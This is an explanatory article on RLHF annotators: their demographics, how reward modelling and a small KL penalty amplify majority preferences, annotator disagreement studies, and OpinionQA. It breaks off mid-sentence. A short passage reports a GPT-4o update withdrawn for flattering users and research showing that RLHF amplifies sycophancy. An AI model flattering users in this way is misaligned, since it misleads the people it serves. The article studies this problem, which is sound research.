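| Aged 55 to 64 | 5.3% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0% |
| High school only | 10.5% |
| Undergraduate degree | 52.6% |
| Master's degree | 36.8% |
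| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Fourteen people, about 74 percent, were under 35, and two people, or 10.5 percent, had only a high-school education. The nationality figures fit 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Ten people described themselves as Southeast Asian, though only four were Filipino. The Bangladeshis probably chose that category because the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian one.

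Nobody aged 65 or over replied, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI hired nobody of that age. Suppose the pool had 40 people, $k$ of them over 65, and everyone was equally likely to reply. The probability that 19 replies include none of the older people is

$$P(\text{none}) = \binom{40-k}{19} \Big/ \binom{40}{19}$$

If the pool had one older annotator, the chance that the survey missed that person is 52.5 percent. If it had four, the chance of missing them all is $\frac{21 \cdot 20 \cdot 19 \cdot 18}{40 \cdot 39 \cdot 38 \cdot 37}$, or about 6.5 percent, so the survey could have missed a tenth of the pool. It is much harder to believe that the pool had the age mix of the invented town described earlier, where one adult in five was over 65, because the pool would then have had eight older annotators, and the chance of missing all eight is about 0.3 percent.

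The same reasoning applies to education. If ten of the 40 annotators had no degree, a random sample of 19 would include two or fewer of those ten about 5 percent of the time. The survey results are therefore consistent with at most about a quarter of the pool having no degree.

Both calculations assume that the people who replied were a random sample, which a voluntary survey doesn't guarantee. A busy 40-year-old parent may be less likely to answer than a 22-year-old student. The survey also counts each person once, however many answers they ranked.

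### From rankings to rewards

For each request, an annotator ranked four to nine answers. The team split each ranking into all possible pairs and dropped ties, so nine answers gave up to 36 comparisons. The reward model's training data covered 33,207 requests, or about 830 per annotator if 40 people shared the work equally. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison to save money. Where two people would have disagreed, the data usually contain only one person's judgment.

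The reward model's scores are called rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share $p$ of choices favour A and the model fits them exactly, the gap between the rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

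$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split gives a gap of zero. A 60:40 split gives $\log 1.5$, or 0.405.

That gap can arise in different ways. All 40 annotators might find the answers nearly equal and each choose A six times in ten, or 24 might always choose A and 16 always choose B. The reward model ends up with the same 0.405 either way, although in the second case 16 people consistently preferred the answer it scores lower. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes each annotator as having their own unobserved reward function, but most of the methods it covers take only the pooled comparisons as input.

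### From rewards to answers

OpenAI then trained the chat model to earn high rewards, starting from a version of GPT-3 that had been instruction-tuned on answers the annotators wrote. The training penalized the model for moving away from that starting version, because without a penalty a model can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

For a given request, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the trained model's. Training tries to maximise

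$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

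$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The reward scales each answer's original probability up or down. The formula divides the reward by the penalty $\beta$, so when $\beta$ is small, a slight preference becomes a large difference in output. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and annotators prefer A with probability $p$, the odds of A over B become $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$.

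| Annotators' split | Reward gap | Odds of A at $\beta = 1$ | Odds of A at $\beta = 0.1$ | Odds of A at $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 0.040 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 55:45 | 0.201 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 23,000 to 1 |
| 60:40 | 0.405 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 640 million to 1 |

At $\beta = 1$, a 60:40 split among annotators becomes a 60:40 split in the model's answers. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the minority's answer almost disappears. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example in which, with no penalty ($\beta = 0$), even a 51:49 split would lead the model to give only the majority's answer.

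The penalty also determines how much web text and annotators each influence the model's answers. Suppose the starting model gives B nine times as often as A. At $\beta = 1$, the annotators' 60:40 preference for A raises A's share of the answers from 10 percent to about 14 percent, so the model still mostly gives the answer it favored before. At $\beta = 0.02$, it gives A about 70 million times as often as B.

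Hiring a more representative group would do little to preserve a minority's answer under these conditions. Suppose younger people choose A 60 percent of the time and older people choose B 60 percent of the time. (The labelling experiments address whether age changes labels in practice.) With only younger annotators, the split is 60:40. If a fifth of the annotators are older, it becomes 56:44, and the odds of the model giving A over B at $\beta = 0.02$ fall from 640 million to one to about 170,000 to one. A user would still almost never see B. Recruitment matters most when it changes which answer most annotators prefer, or when training keeps the proportions instead of heavily favouring the more popular answer.

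Real training stops well short of these odds. OpenAI generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 requests during this stage, so the model practised on each request only about eight times. The formula also lets each answer's probability change freely, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for everything it writes. The final version of InstructGPT was also trained to keep predicting ordinary web text well, which the formula leaves out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same formula to ask what happens when annotators' working conditions shift their choices, and they stress that the size of the effect in a real system needs measuring. The 640 million therefore shows the direction in which training pushes and how strong the push can be, but it doesn't predict what InstructGPT did.

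OpenAI chose such a small penalty after testing a range of values. Human raters gave poor scores to models trained with a $\beta$ of 0 or 2, and the best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02. But a rater who scores answers one at a time can't mark a model down for giving everyone the same good answer, so this way of choosing $\beta$ doesn't account for variety.

Training may eliminate some answers even when annotators like them all equally, although by the formula they should keep the proportions they had in the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training with a small penalty can push a model towards a single acceptable answer, because repeating one answer is easier to learn than the ideal mixture. The argument concerns rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, so it applies to annotators' preferences only by analogy.

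### Anthropic's and Google's early annotators

Anthropic collected its own comparisons at about the same time and gave its annotators more freedom, largely leaving them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how US-based crowd workers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn to score such replies low.

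In Anthropic's comparisons, as in most of InstructGPT's, only one person judged each pair of answers. But that person had also written the request and knew what they wanted from it, whereas OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to strangers' requests. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. It left out those where the worker expressed only the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, however strong the preference.

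Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers only about 63 percent of the time, but they did not use agreement to choose workers. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, so a company that hires for agreement may lose them. Anthropic instead judged workers by the quality and variety of their writing, which probably biases selection toward people with more education.

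The number of workers is a poor guide to whose judgements the data contain. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80 percent of their data, and they went on to work regularly with a "select" group of about 30. In the harmlessness task, about 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues describe this task in more detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

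Anthropic's demographic table covers 115 general workers and 28 select workers. The 115 are those who answered the survey, out of the 324 who worked on the harmlessness task. Google published similar figures for the US workers who judged the safety of answers from its chat model LaMDA (*LaMDA* (2022)).

| Annotators | Under 35 | 65 or over | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 74% | 0% | 11% |
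| Anthropic, general workers | 25% | 2% | 35% |
| Anthropic, select workers | 46% | 0% | 18% |
| Google, LaMDA safety | 45% | 4% | 23% |

Anthropic's general workers were much older than OpenAI's annotators, so crowd workers aren't always young. Both pools were short of people over 65 and people without degrees. Ganguli and colleagues cite a census figure showing that 32.9 percent of Americans have at least a college degree, which means about two-thirds don't. This comparison is less useful for InstructGPT, because the nationalities of the annotators who answered its survey suggest that most lived or had grown up outside the United States.

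Anthropic's older workers also had less influence on what counted as helpful. The 28 select workers, none of whom was over 54, received the high-priority tasks. The general workers, who included 18 aged 55 or over, mainly did the harmlessness task, on a less regular schedule. The survey was anonymous, so Anthropic could not link workers' ages to their choices, and nobody can check how much those 18 contributed.

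Researchers still use these people's judgements. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on 70,781 of Anthropic's comparisons, tests them on 3,805, and calls the collection a standard benchmark. A method that scores well on it is good at predicting which responses a small number of Americans on a crowd-work platform preferred in 2022.

### Who supplies the judgements now

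Models now do much of this work, as they did in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference training. In December 2022, Anthropic began replacing crowd workers' judgements about harm with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for its Claude models and explained that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers. The people who write the constitution therefore influence which answers are preferred. Collective Constitutional AI addresses whether the public should help write these principles.

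For specialist subjects, developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers, recruited by companies such as Surge AI and Mercor. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical answers in which a model grades each answer against criteria written by 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. HealthBench is for evaluation, but developers can also use such criteria as rewards in training. Everyone on such a panel has a degree, however international it is. Most patients would want people with that training to set the criteria for a question about drug doses. It is less clear that they alone should set them for a question about how frankly to discuss a terminal illness, where patients know something that doctors may not.

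Users also supply feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people too much. The company said the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that if the preferences of any group of judges give agreeable answers a higher average reward, training makes the model more agreeable. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and the model's behaviour drifted in every setup they tried. Relying on users' clicks can still bring coverage and non-response errors, even though users far outnumber the 40 contractors.

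Companies still use paid annotators but publish less about them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, which covers the model's training and safety, mentions data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their data. It commits the company to using platforms that pay workers fairly, but doesn't give the workers' ages, education levels or nationalities.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found that large AI companies hire much of this labour through outside vendors, some of which run platforms with tens of thousands of workers. Public sources rarely show which workers did which tasks or what they had seen beforehand. Outsiders often can't tell whether a thousand choices came from a thousand people or from ten, because the comparison data they can study don't reliably identify the annotator.

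People who work for one vendor in one region may share habits and instructions, so a larger workforce isn't necessarily more varied. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a formula from survey sampling. If annotators work in clusters of $n$ people and the correlation between judgements within a cluster is $\rho$, the number of independent opinions is the number of annotators divided by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives about 48 independent opinions, not many more than the number of annotators OpenAI hired for InstructGPT. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators who do this work.

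## POPQUORN and later experiments: whether an annotator's age, education or race changes the label

Most of the annotators who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35 and had degrees. That skew affects a model only if older people and people without degrees would have labelled the same texts differently. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) looked for such differences in POPQUORN, their data set of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. The research platform Prolific sampled these people to match the US population on sex, age and race.

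### What POPQUORN found

The annotators worked on four tasks. One group of 262 rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 506 rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails on a similar scale, 459 answered reading questions by highlighting words in a passage, and 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite.

For the two rating tasks, Pei and Jurgens used regressions to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The regressions also account for some texts being more offensive or polite than others. The table gives the differences in points on the five-point scale.

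| Comparison | Offensiveness of comments | Politeness of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 29, compared with 18 to 25 | −0.19 | +0.29 |
| Aged 60 to 64, compared with 18 to 25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Over 65, compared with 18 to 25 | +0.12 | +0.21 |
| Black, compared with White | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

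People in their early sixties rated the same comment about half a point more offensive than people in their late twenties. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to the way people write on Reddit. Education made no clear difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with degrees rated the same emails less polite. On the reading questions, which were scored out of 100, people with graduate degrees scored 6 points higher than people who had finished only high school. Those questions have right answers, so that gap reflects accuracy more than point of view.

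The age effects are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Each person rated about 50 comments, and the regression treats those ratings as if they came from 50 different people. Only about 25 people fell into each age band. If people's habitual harshness varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of the difference between two bands would be about 0.14. The effect for people in their early sixties would be a little over twice that, and the effect for people over 65 would be smaller than the standard error. The education effect on politeness is probably more reliable, because the 506 people fell into only three levels of education.

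Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with scores that an earlier team had collected for the same comments. The White annotators' average ratings correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and the Black and Asian annotators' at about 0.4. They conclude that the earlier annotators were probably mostly White. But a representative sample supplies roughly six White raters per comment for every Black one, and averaging more ratings removes more noise. If ratings of the same comment correlate at $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them multiplies their correlation with an outside score by

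$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

Agreement among POPQUORN's raters was about 0.29. Setting $\rho$ to that value and $n$ to 6 gives a factor of about 1.6, which would raise 0.4 to 0.64. The number of raters could therefore explain nearly all of the gap.

### How a different pool can reverse a majority vote

POPQUORN estimates that graduates aged 18 to 25 rate an email about 0.29 points less polite than would a pool of people evenly spread in age, a third of whom have degrees. In an invented example, the young graduates rate an email 3.35 on average and the balanced pool rates it 3.64. If individual opinions vary around each average with a standard deviation of one point, and anyone above 3.5 calls the email polite, then 44 percent of the young graduates and 56 percent of the balanced pool call it polite, so a majority vote gives opposite labels in the two groups.

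Only borderline emails change label in this way. If the young graduates' average were 2.5, both pools would call the email impolite. Developers rarely ask hundreds of people about one email. With five annotators, the majority says "polite" 39 percent of the time if they are young graduates and 61 percent of the time if they come from the balanced pool. For a single email, chance often matters more than recruitment. Over thousands of borderline emails, the chance errors largely cancel out, but the effect of recruitment remains.

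*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents DICES, a set of safety ratings from researchers at Google and two British universities. The researchers asked 123 Americans to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and then removed 19 raters whose work looked careless. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user gets back.

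Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of the 104 remaining raters called this reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. About 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, but 36 percent of the 25 White raters did, so a majority vote of the White raters alone would not have flagged it. Age made a smaller difference. Among raters from Generation X or older, 67 percent called it unsafe, compared with 55 percent of those from Generation Z.

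Homan and colleagues then analysed 1,340 conversations from the DICES data set, rated by 252 people in the United States and India. Their statistical model accounted for how strict each rater was, which POPQUORN's regression did not. Race alone made no clear difference across the whole set, although some combinations of race and gender did. Each generation gave an estimated 35 percent fewer "safe" ratings than the next younger one. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake. Both data sets suggest that older raters are stricter about harmful text, and the evidence from DICES is stronger.

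### Beliefs matter more than race

Two people of the same age and race can disagree about what counts as toxic because their beliefs differ. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 US crowd workers to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Black workers gave these an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White workers gave them 3.59.

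That gap is close to the one in POPQUORN, but it explains only about 1 percent of the variation between workers. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs explain about 26 percent (a correlation of −0.51). Workers who thought hate speech did little harm, or who highly valued the freedom to offend, also gave these posts lower ratings. A strong link with racist beliefs is unsurprising, because the questions on that scale cover nearly the same thing as the labelling task. But a developer who balanced a pool by race and recruited mostly people with one set of beliefs could still get quite skewed labels.

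The kind of text matters too. Workers with more traditional values found swearing more offensive, but Black and White workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. In a second study, closer to an ordinary labelling job, with 173 workers and 571 posts, Sap and colleagues again found that people who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. The researchers did not analyse age or education in either study.

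### Why group membership predicts so little about one person

Critics of this research argue that someone's age, race and education help very little in predicting how that person will label a text. If so, recruiting by demographic group is a poor way to collect different views. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, link this criticism to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

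Researchers trained a classifier to predict the toxicity labels of 5,002 individual annotators. It had a separate output layer for each person, so it could learn that person's habits from about 22 earlier labels. The researchers then added a layer shared by everyone in the same age group, and did the same for education, gender and sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions over either the original classifier or the random groups. For annotators aged 18 to 24, for example, the score was 60.4 with real age groups and 60.5 with random ones.

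This classifier already had each person's past labels, so group membership had little left to add. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions for people whose past labels the model did not have. Both creators of POPQUORN took part in the study, which used POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, DICES and two other data sets, with 2,614 annotators in all. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on some annotators' ratings and tested it on other people. Giving the model each new person's age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions over the text alone.

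The same details did help with annotators whose ratings were already in the training data. But the improvement came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique, so the model could use their profile to identify them. An ID number worked much better than the profile. These results also give a reason to doubt the practice of asking a model to answer as a member of some group.

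Average differences between groups can still be real. Take POPQUORN's gap of 0.29 points between Black and White raters, and assume that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. If the two groups are the same size and the gap is $d$ standard deviations, group membership explains this share of the variation:

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

With $d = 0.29$, race explains about 2 percent of the variance in ratings. A randomly chosen Black rater would find a comment more offensive than a randomly chosen White rater about 58 percent of the time, slightly above the 50 percent expected if the groups did not differ. Knowing someone's race would reduce the typical error in guessing their rating by about 1 percent. But with 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.06 standard deviations, so a survey would detect the gap easily.

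Demographics predict an individual annotator's labels poorly, but a skewed pool may still matter, because a reward model is trained on many people's judgements together and a small average difference between groups can shift the total. The poor prediction does give a reason not to rely on quotas. Adding one retired person to a panel of five doesn't give the panel "the older view", because retired people disagree with one another nearly as much as everyone else does. A developer who wants a range of views would do better to ask annotators about their beliefs, or record how each one labels, than to rely on age and education alone.

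Demographics may also matter more when the text concerns a particular group. Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 experiment used a broad collection of toxic comments, and they expect that group layers would help more with comments about the groups they modelled. Race seems to have mattered a great deal in the lynching conversation, for example.

### Training models on different groups' ratings

Different labels do not always produce noticeably different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a chatbot without safety training. Each person rated five answers to requests that involved gender. They rated qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, which is how well the answer recognises the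 user's feelings.

Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Age had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, although it did in DICES. But people aged 51 to 60 found the answers 40.6 percent less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

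Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train separate versions of seven language models on different groups' ratings, with the same number of ratings from each group being compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
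| Liberals, compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White people, compared with Black people | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

The points are percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, so choosing women or men as raters made about a seventh as much difference as the training. For emotional awareness, training on everyone's ratings added only 8.3 points, and the differences between groups were more than half that size.

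These results don't show that White or liberal raters produce better models. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with expert judgements 85 percent of the time, but neither can substitute for the judgements of the people whose ratings trained each model. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and they might also give the model trained on their ratings a higher score than GPT-4o-mini did.

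It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the groups themselves. Participants rated random selections from 1,761 answers, so two groups' training data covered partly different answers. All seven models learned from the same sets of ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that another sample of men and women would give the same result. Comparing the groups with random sets of raters, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would help separate these effects.

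Ali and colleagues didn't train models on different age groups because they had found no consistent effect of age on the two qualities they were studying. They also had only 46 participants over 60, and their analysis did not include education. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer hired more older people or more people without degrees.

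In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined which annotators trained models most resemble. They gave four small models from Meta and Alibaba the same kinds of content moderation tasks as human annotators, and paid special attention to "ghost predictions", where a model chose a label that no human had chosen for that text. They built a numerical profile of each model from these cases and compared it with profiles of how far each annotator's labels differed from the model's predictions.

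Lai and colleagues took the quarter of annotators most similar to each model and checked what share of each of ten demographic groups fell in that quarter. If demographics made no difference, each share would be about 25 percent. When they built the models' profiles from three outside data sets, the shares ranged from about 22 percent for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa to about 29 percent for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. They suggest that all four models learned a similar bias from web text.

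The evidence for that is weak. The African group had 169 men, so chance alone would often move its figure by 3 points. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers built the profiles from the data set that these annotators had labelled. With those profiles, 27 percent of the African men fell in the closest quarter for one of the Llama models, and the group with the lowest figure varied from model to model. None of the ten groups included anyone over 50.

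### Majority votes and lost disagreement

Recruiting a varied pool of annotators achieves less if the developer then keeps only the most popular label. Ali and colleagues found that participants disagreed on 85 percent of the answers rated by more than one person. To see what happens to this disagreement in training, they prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the same seven models on each version.

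| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Take a majority vote | 15.8 |
| Use only the first person's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53 percent better than taking a majority vote. Some of the improvement could come from having more data, since each answer had 3.1 raters on average and the models therefore had about three times as many ratings to learn from. But averaging, which leaves one rating per answer just as a majority vote does, worked almost as well as keeping them all. The majority vote therefore seems to have lost useful information, probably how strongly the minority objected. If two people rate an answer 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority vote is 1, while the average is about 2.3.

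The difference between an average and a vote may also help explain a result from DICES. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority label differed from the label given by Google's safety experts for 34 percent of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the majority had called it safe. A conversation that 45 percent of raters consider unsafe still counts as safe under a majority vote. The experts also write the safety guidelines, so they may apply a stricter standard than the public.

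Some disagreement is error. Aroyo and colleagues had good reason to remove raters who rushed or gave every conversation the same label, and they acknowledge that separating careless answers from sincere differences needs more work. But much of the disagreement must come from stable differences between people. In the 2025 experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, annotators' ID numbers improved predictions considerably and brought the model closer to the real spread of ratings on texts where people disagreed. The ID numbers would have helped little if all disagreement were careless.

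Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that the field still too often treats disagreement as noise to remove. Their review is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much this changes the models, but they identify ways disagreement can disappear before anyone combines the labels. Workers who fear losing pay may give the label they think the client wants. Increasingly, a model labels the text first and a person only checks it, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. An annotator who would have called a comment offensive may then leave the model's "not offensive" label in place, so the data will show no disagreement.

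## OpinionQA: nine models compared with 60 groups of Americans

When annotators disagree about a label, it can be unclear whose opinions the finished model will give. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) investigated this by giving language models questions from American opinion polls and comparing their answers with those of the people polled. They called the test OpinionQA, and its method soon became the standard way to survey a model.

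The nine models date from 2020 to 2022, so the results describe systems that are several generations old. Four were base models: ada and davinci, a small and a large version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The other five had further training to make them more useful. They were AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta, OpenAI's text-ada-001, and three larger OpenAI models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 and 002 by instruction tuning on answers that people had written, and used reinforcement learning from human feedback for 003.

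### Turning a poll into a test

The questions come from the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people whom the Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly. Pew recruits them by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and it phones households without internet access or gives them a tablet. The panel can therefore reach many people who would never join a crowd-work platform. Pew also weights the answers to correct for people who don't reply.

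Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of these surveys, which Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Each survey had about 2,500 to 10,000 respondents. The topics included guns, race, family life, privacy and economic inequality. The researchers divided the respondents into 60 overlapping groups by age, education, income, religion, marital status, politics and other characteristics.

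The researchers calculated each model's opinion distribution from its next-token probabilities. They showed the model a question, a lettered list of options and the word "Answer:", then looked up the probability of each letter coming next. They set aside the letter for "Refused" and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

In the paper's example, text-davinci-003 has to answer as a Democrat would when asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model's log probabilities are −0.6 for "a great deal" and −0.8 for "a fair amount", which correspond to 55 and 45 percent. The other two options get almost no probability.

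This method ignores any other text the model might have written. The answer letters received at least 30 percent of the probability on average, which the researchers considered reasonable, but for some models most of the probability may have gone to text that wasn't an answer.

### How the score works

Most poll options have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that answers "a fair amount" when everyone else says "a great deal" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all". OpinionQA therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability one option along costs 1, and moving half of it two options along also costs 1. The greatest possible distance on a question with $N$ options is $N-1$, so the score is

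$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}$$

averaged over all the questions. A perfect match scores 1. Options such as "neither" go in the middle of the scale.

Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over four options and a model answers 99/1/0/0. To match the people's answers, 0.59 of the model's probability must move from the first option to the second, 0.30 from the second to the third, and 0.10 from the third to the fourth. The total distance is 0.99. Dividing by 3 gives 0.33, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.67.

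| Answers | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model that nearly always picks the first option | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Model that always picks the second option | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |

The model that nearly always gives the most popular answer does worst of the three. Always picking the second option does better because that option is closer to the middle, so less probability has to be moved far. Spreading probability evenly across the options does best, and a model could do that without any information about what people think.

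Scores across all models and groups ranged only from about 0.66 to 0.84, so a difference of a few hundredths is fairly large for this test, while a difference of a few thousandths means little.

### Which groups the models matched

All 60 groups, including the least typical, were closer to the public's opinions than any model was. Most models' answers matched the public's about as well as Democrats' answers on climate change match Republicans'.

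Fine-tuning lowered the scores of OpenAI's models. When compared with US citizens as a whole, the four base models scored 0.79 to 0.82 and OpenAI's four fine-tuned models scored 0.70 to 0.76. AI21's fine-tuned model scored 0.80, within the base models' range.

| Group | j1-jumbo (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.828 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
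| Postgraduate | 0.794 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.828 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.797 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.797 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.814 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.698 |
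| Widowed | 0.800 | 0.777 | 0.752 | 0.694 |
| Worships more than once a week | 0.807 | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.689 |
| Never attends worship | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.700 |

The four base models closely resembled one another, although two companies had built them. Their answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the models may be alike because they all learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers.

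OpenAI's fine-tuned models shifted towards liberals, graduates and wealthier people only relative to other groups. The base model davinci scored 0.026 lower for postgraduates than for people who hadn't finished high school, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.032 higher for postgraduates. Text-davinci-003 was further from liberals than davinci was, with a score of 0.721 compared with 0.774, but it had moved even further from the other groups.

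The paper also lists groups that all nine models represented poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. The gaps for older and widowed people are clear in the base models. The evidence is weaker for frequent worshippers, because all four base models scored very slightly higher for people who worship more than once a week than for people who never do. Lower scores for frequent worshippers appear mainly in OpenAI's fine-tuned models.

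Santurkar and colleagues offer the test as a way to notice when a model misrepresents a group. They don't think developers should simply try to raise these scores. A model can't match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and few people would want one that reproduced racist views.

### Collapse to the most common view

Text-davinci-003 scored lowest largely because its answers reflected so little disagreement. It typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

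To see whose views it had settled on, the researchers compared it with exaggerated versions of each group's opinions. They used temperature scaling, which raises each option's share $p_i$ to a power and rescales the results:

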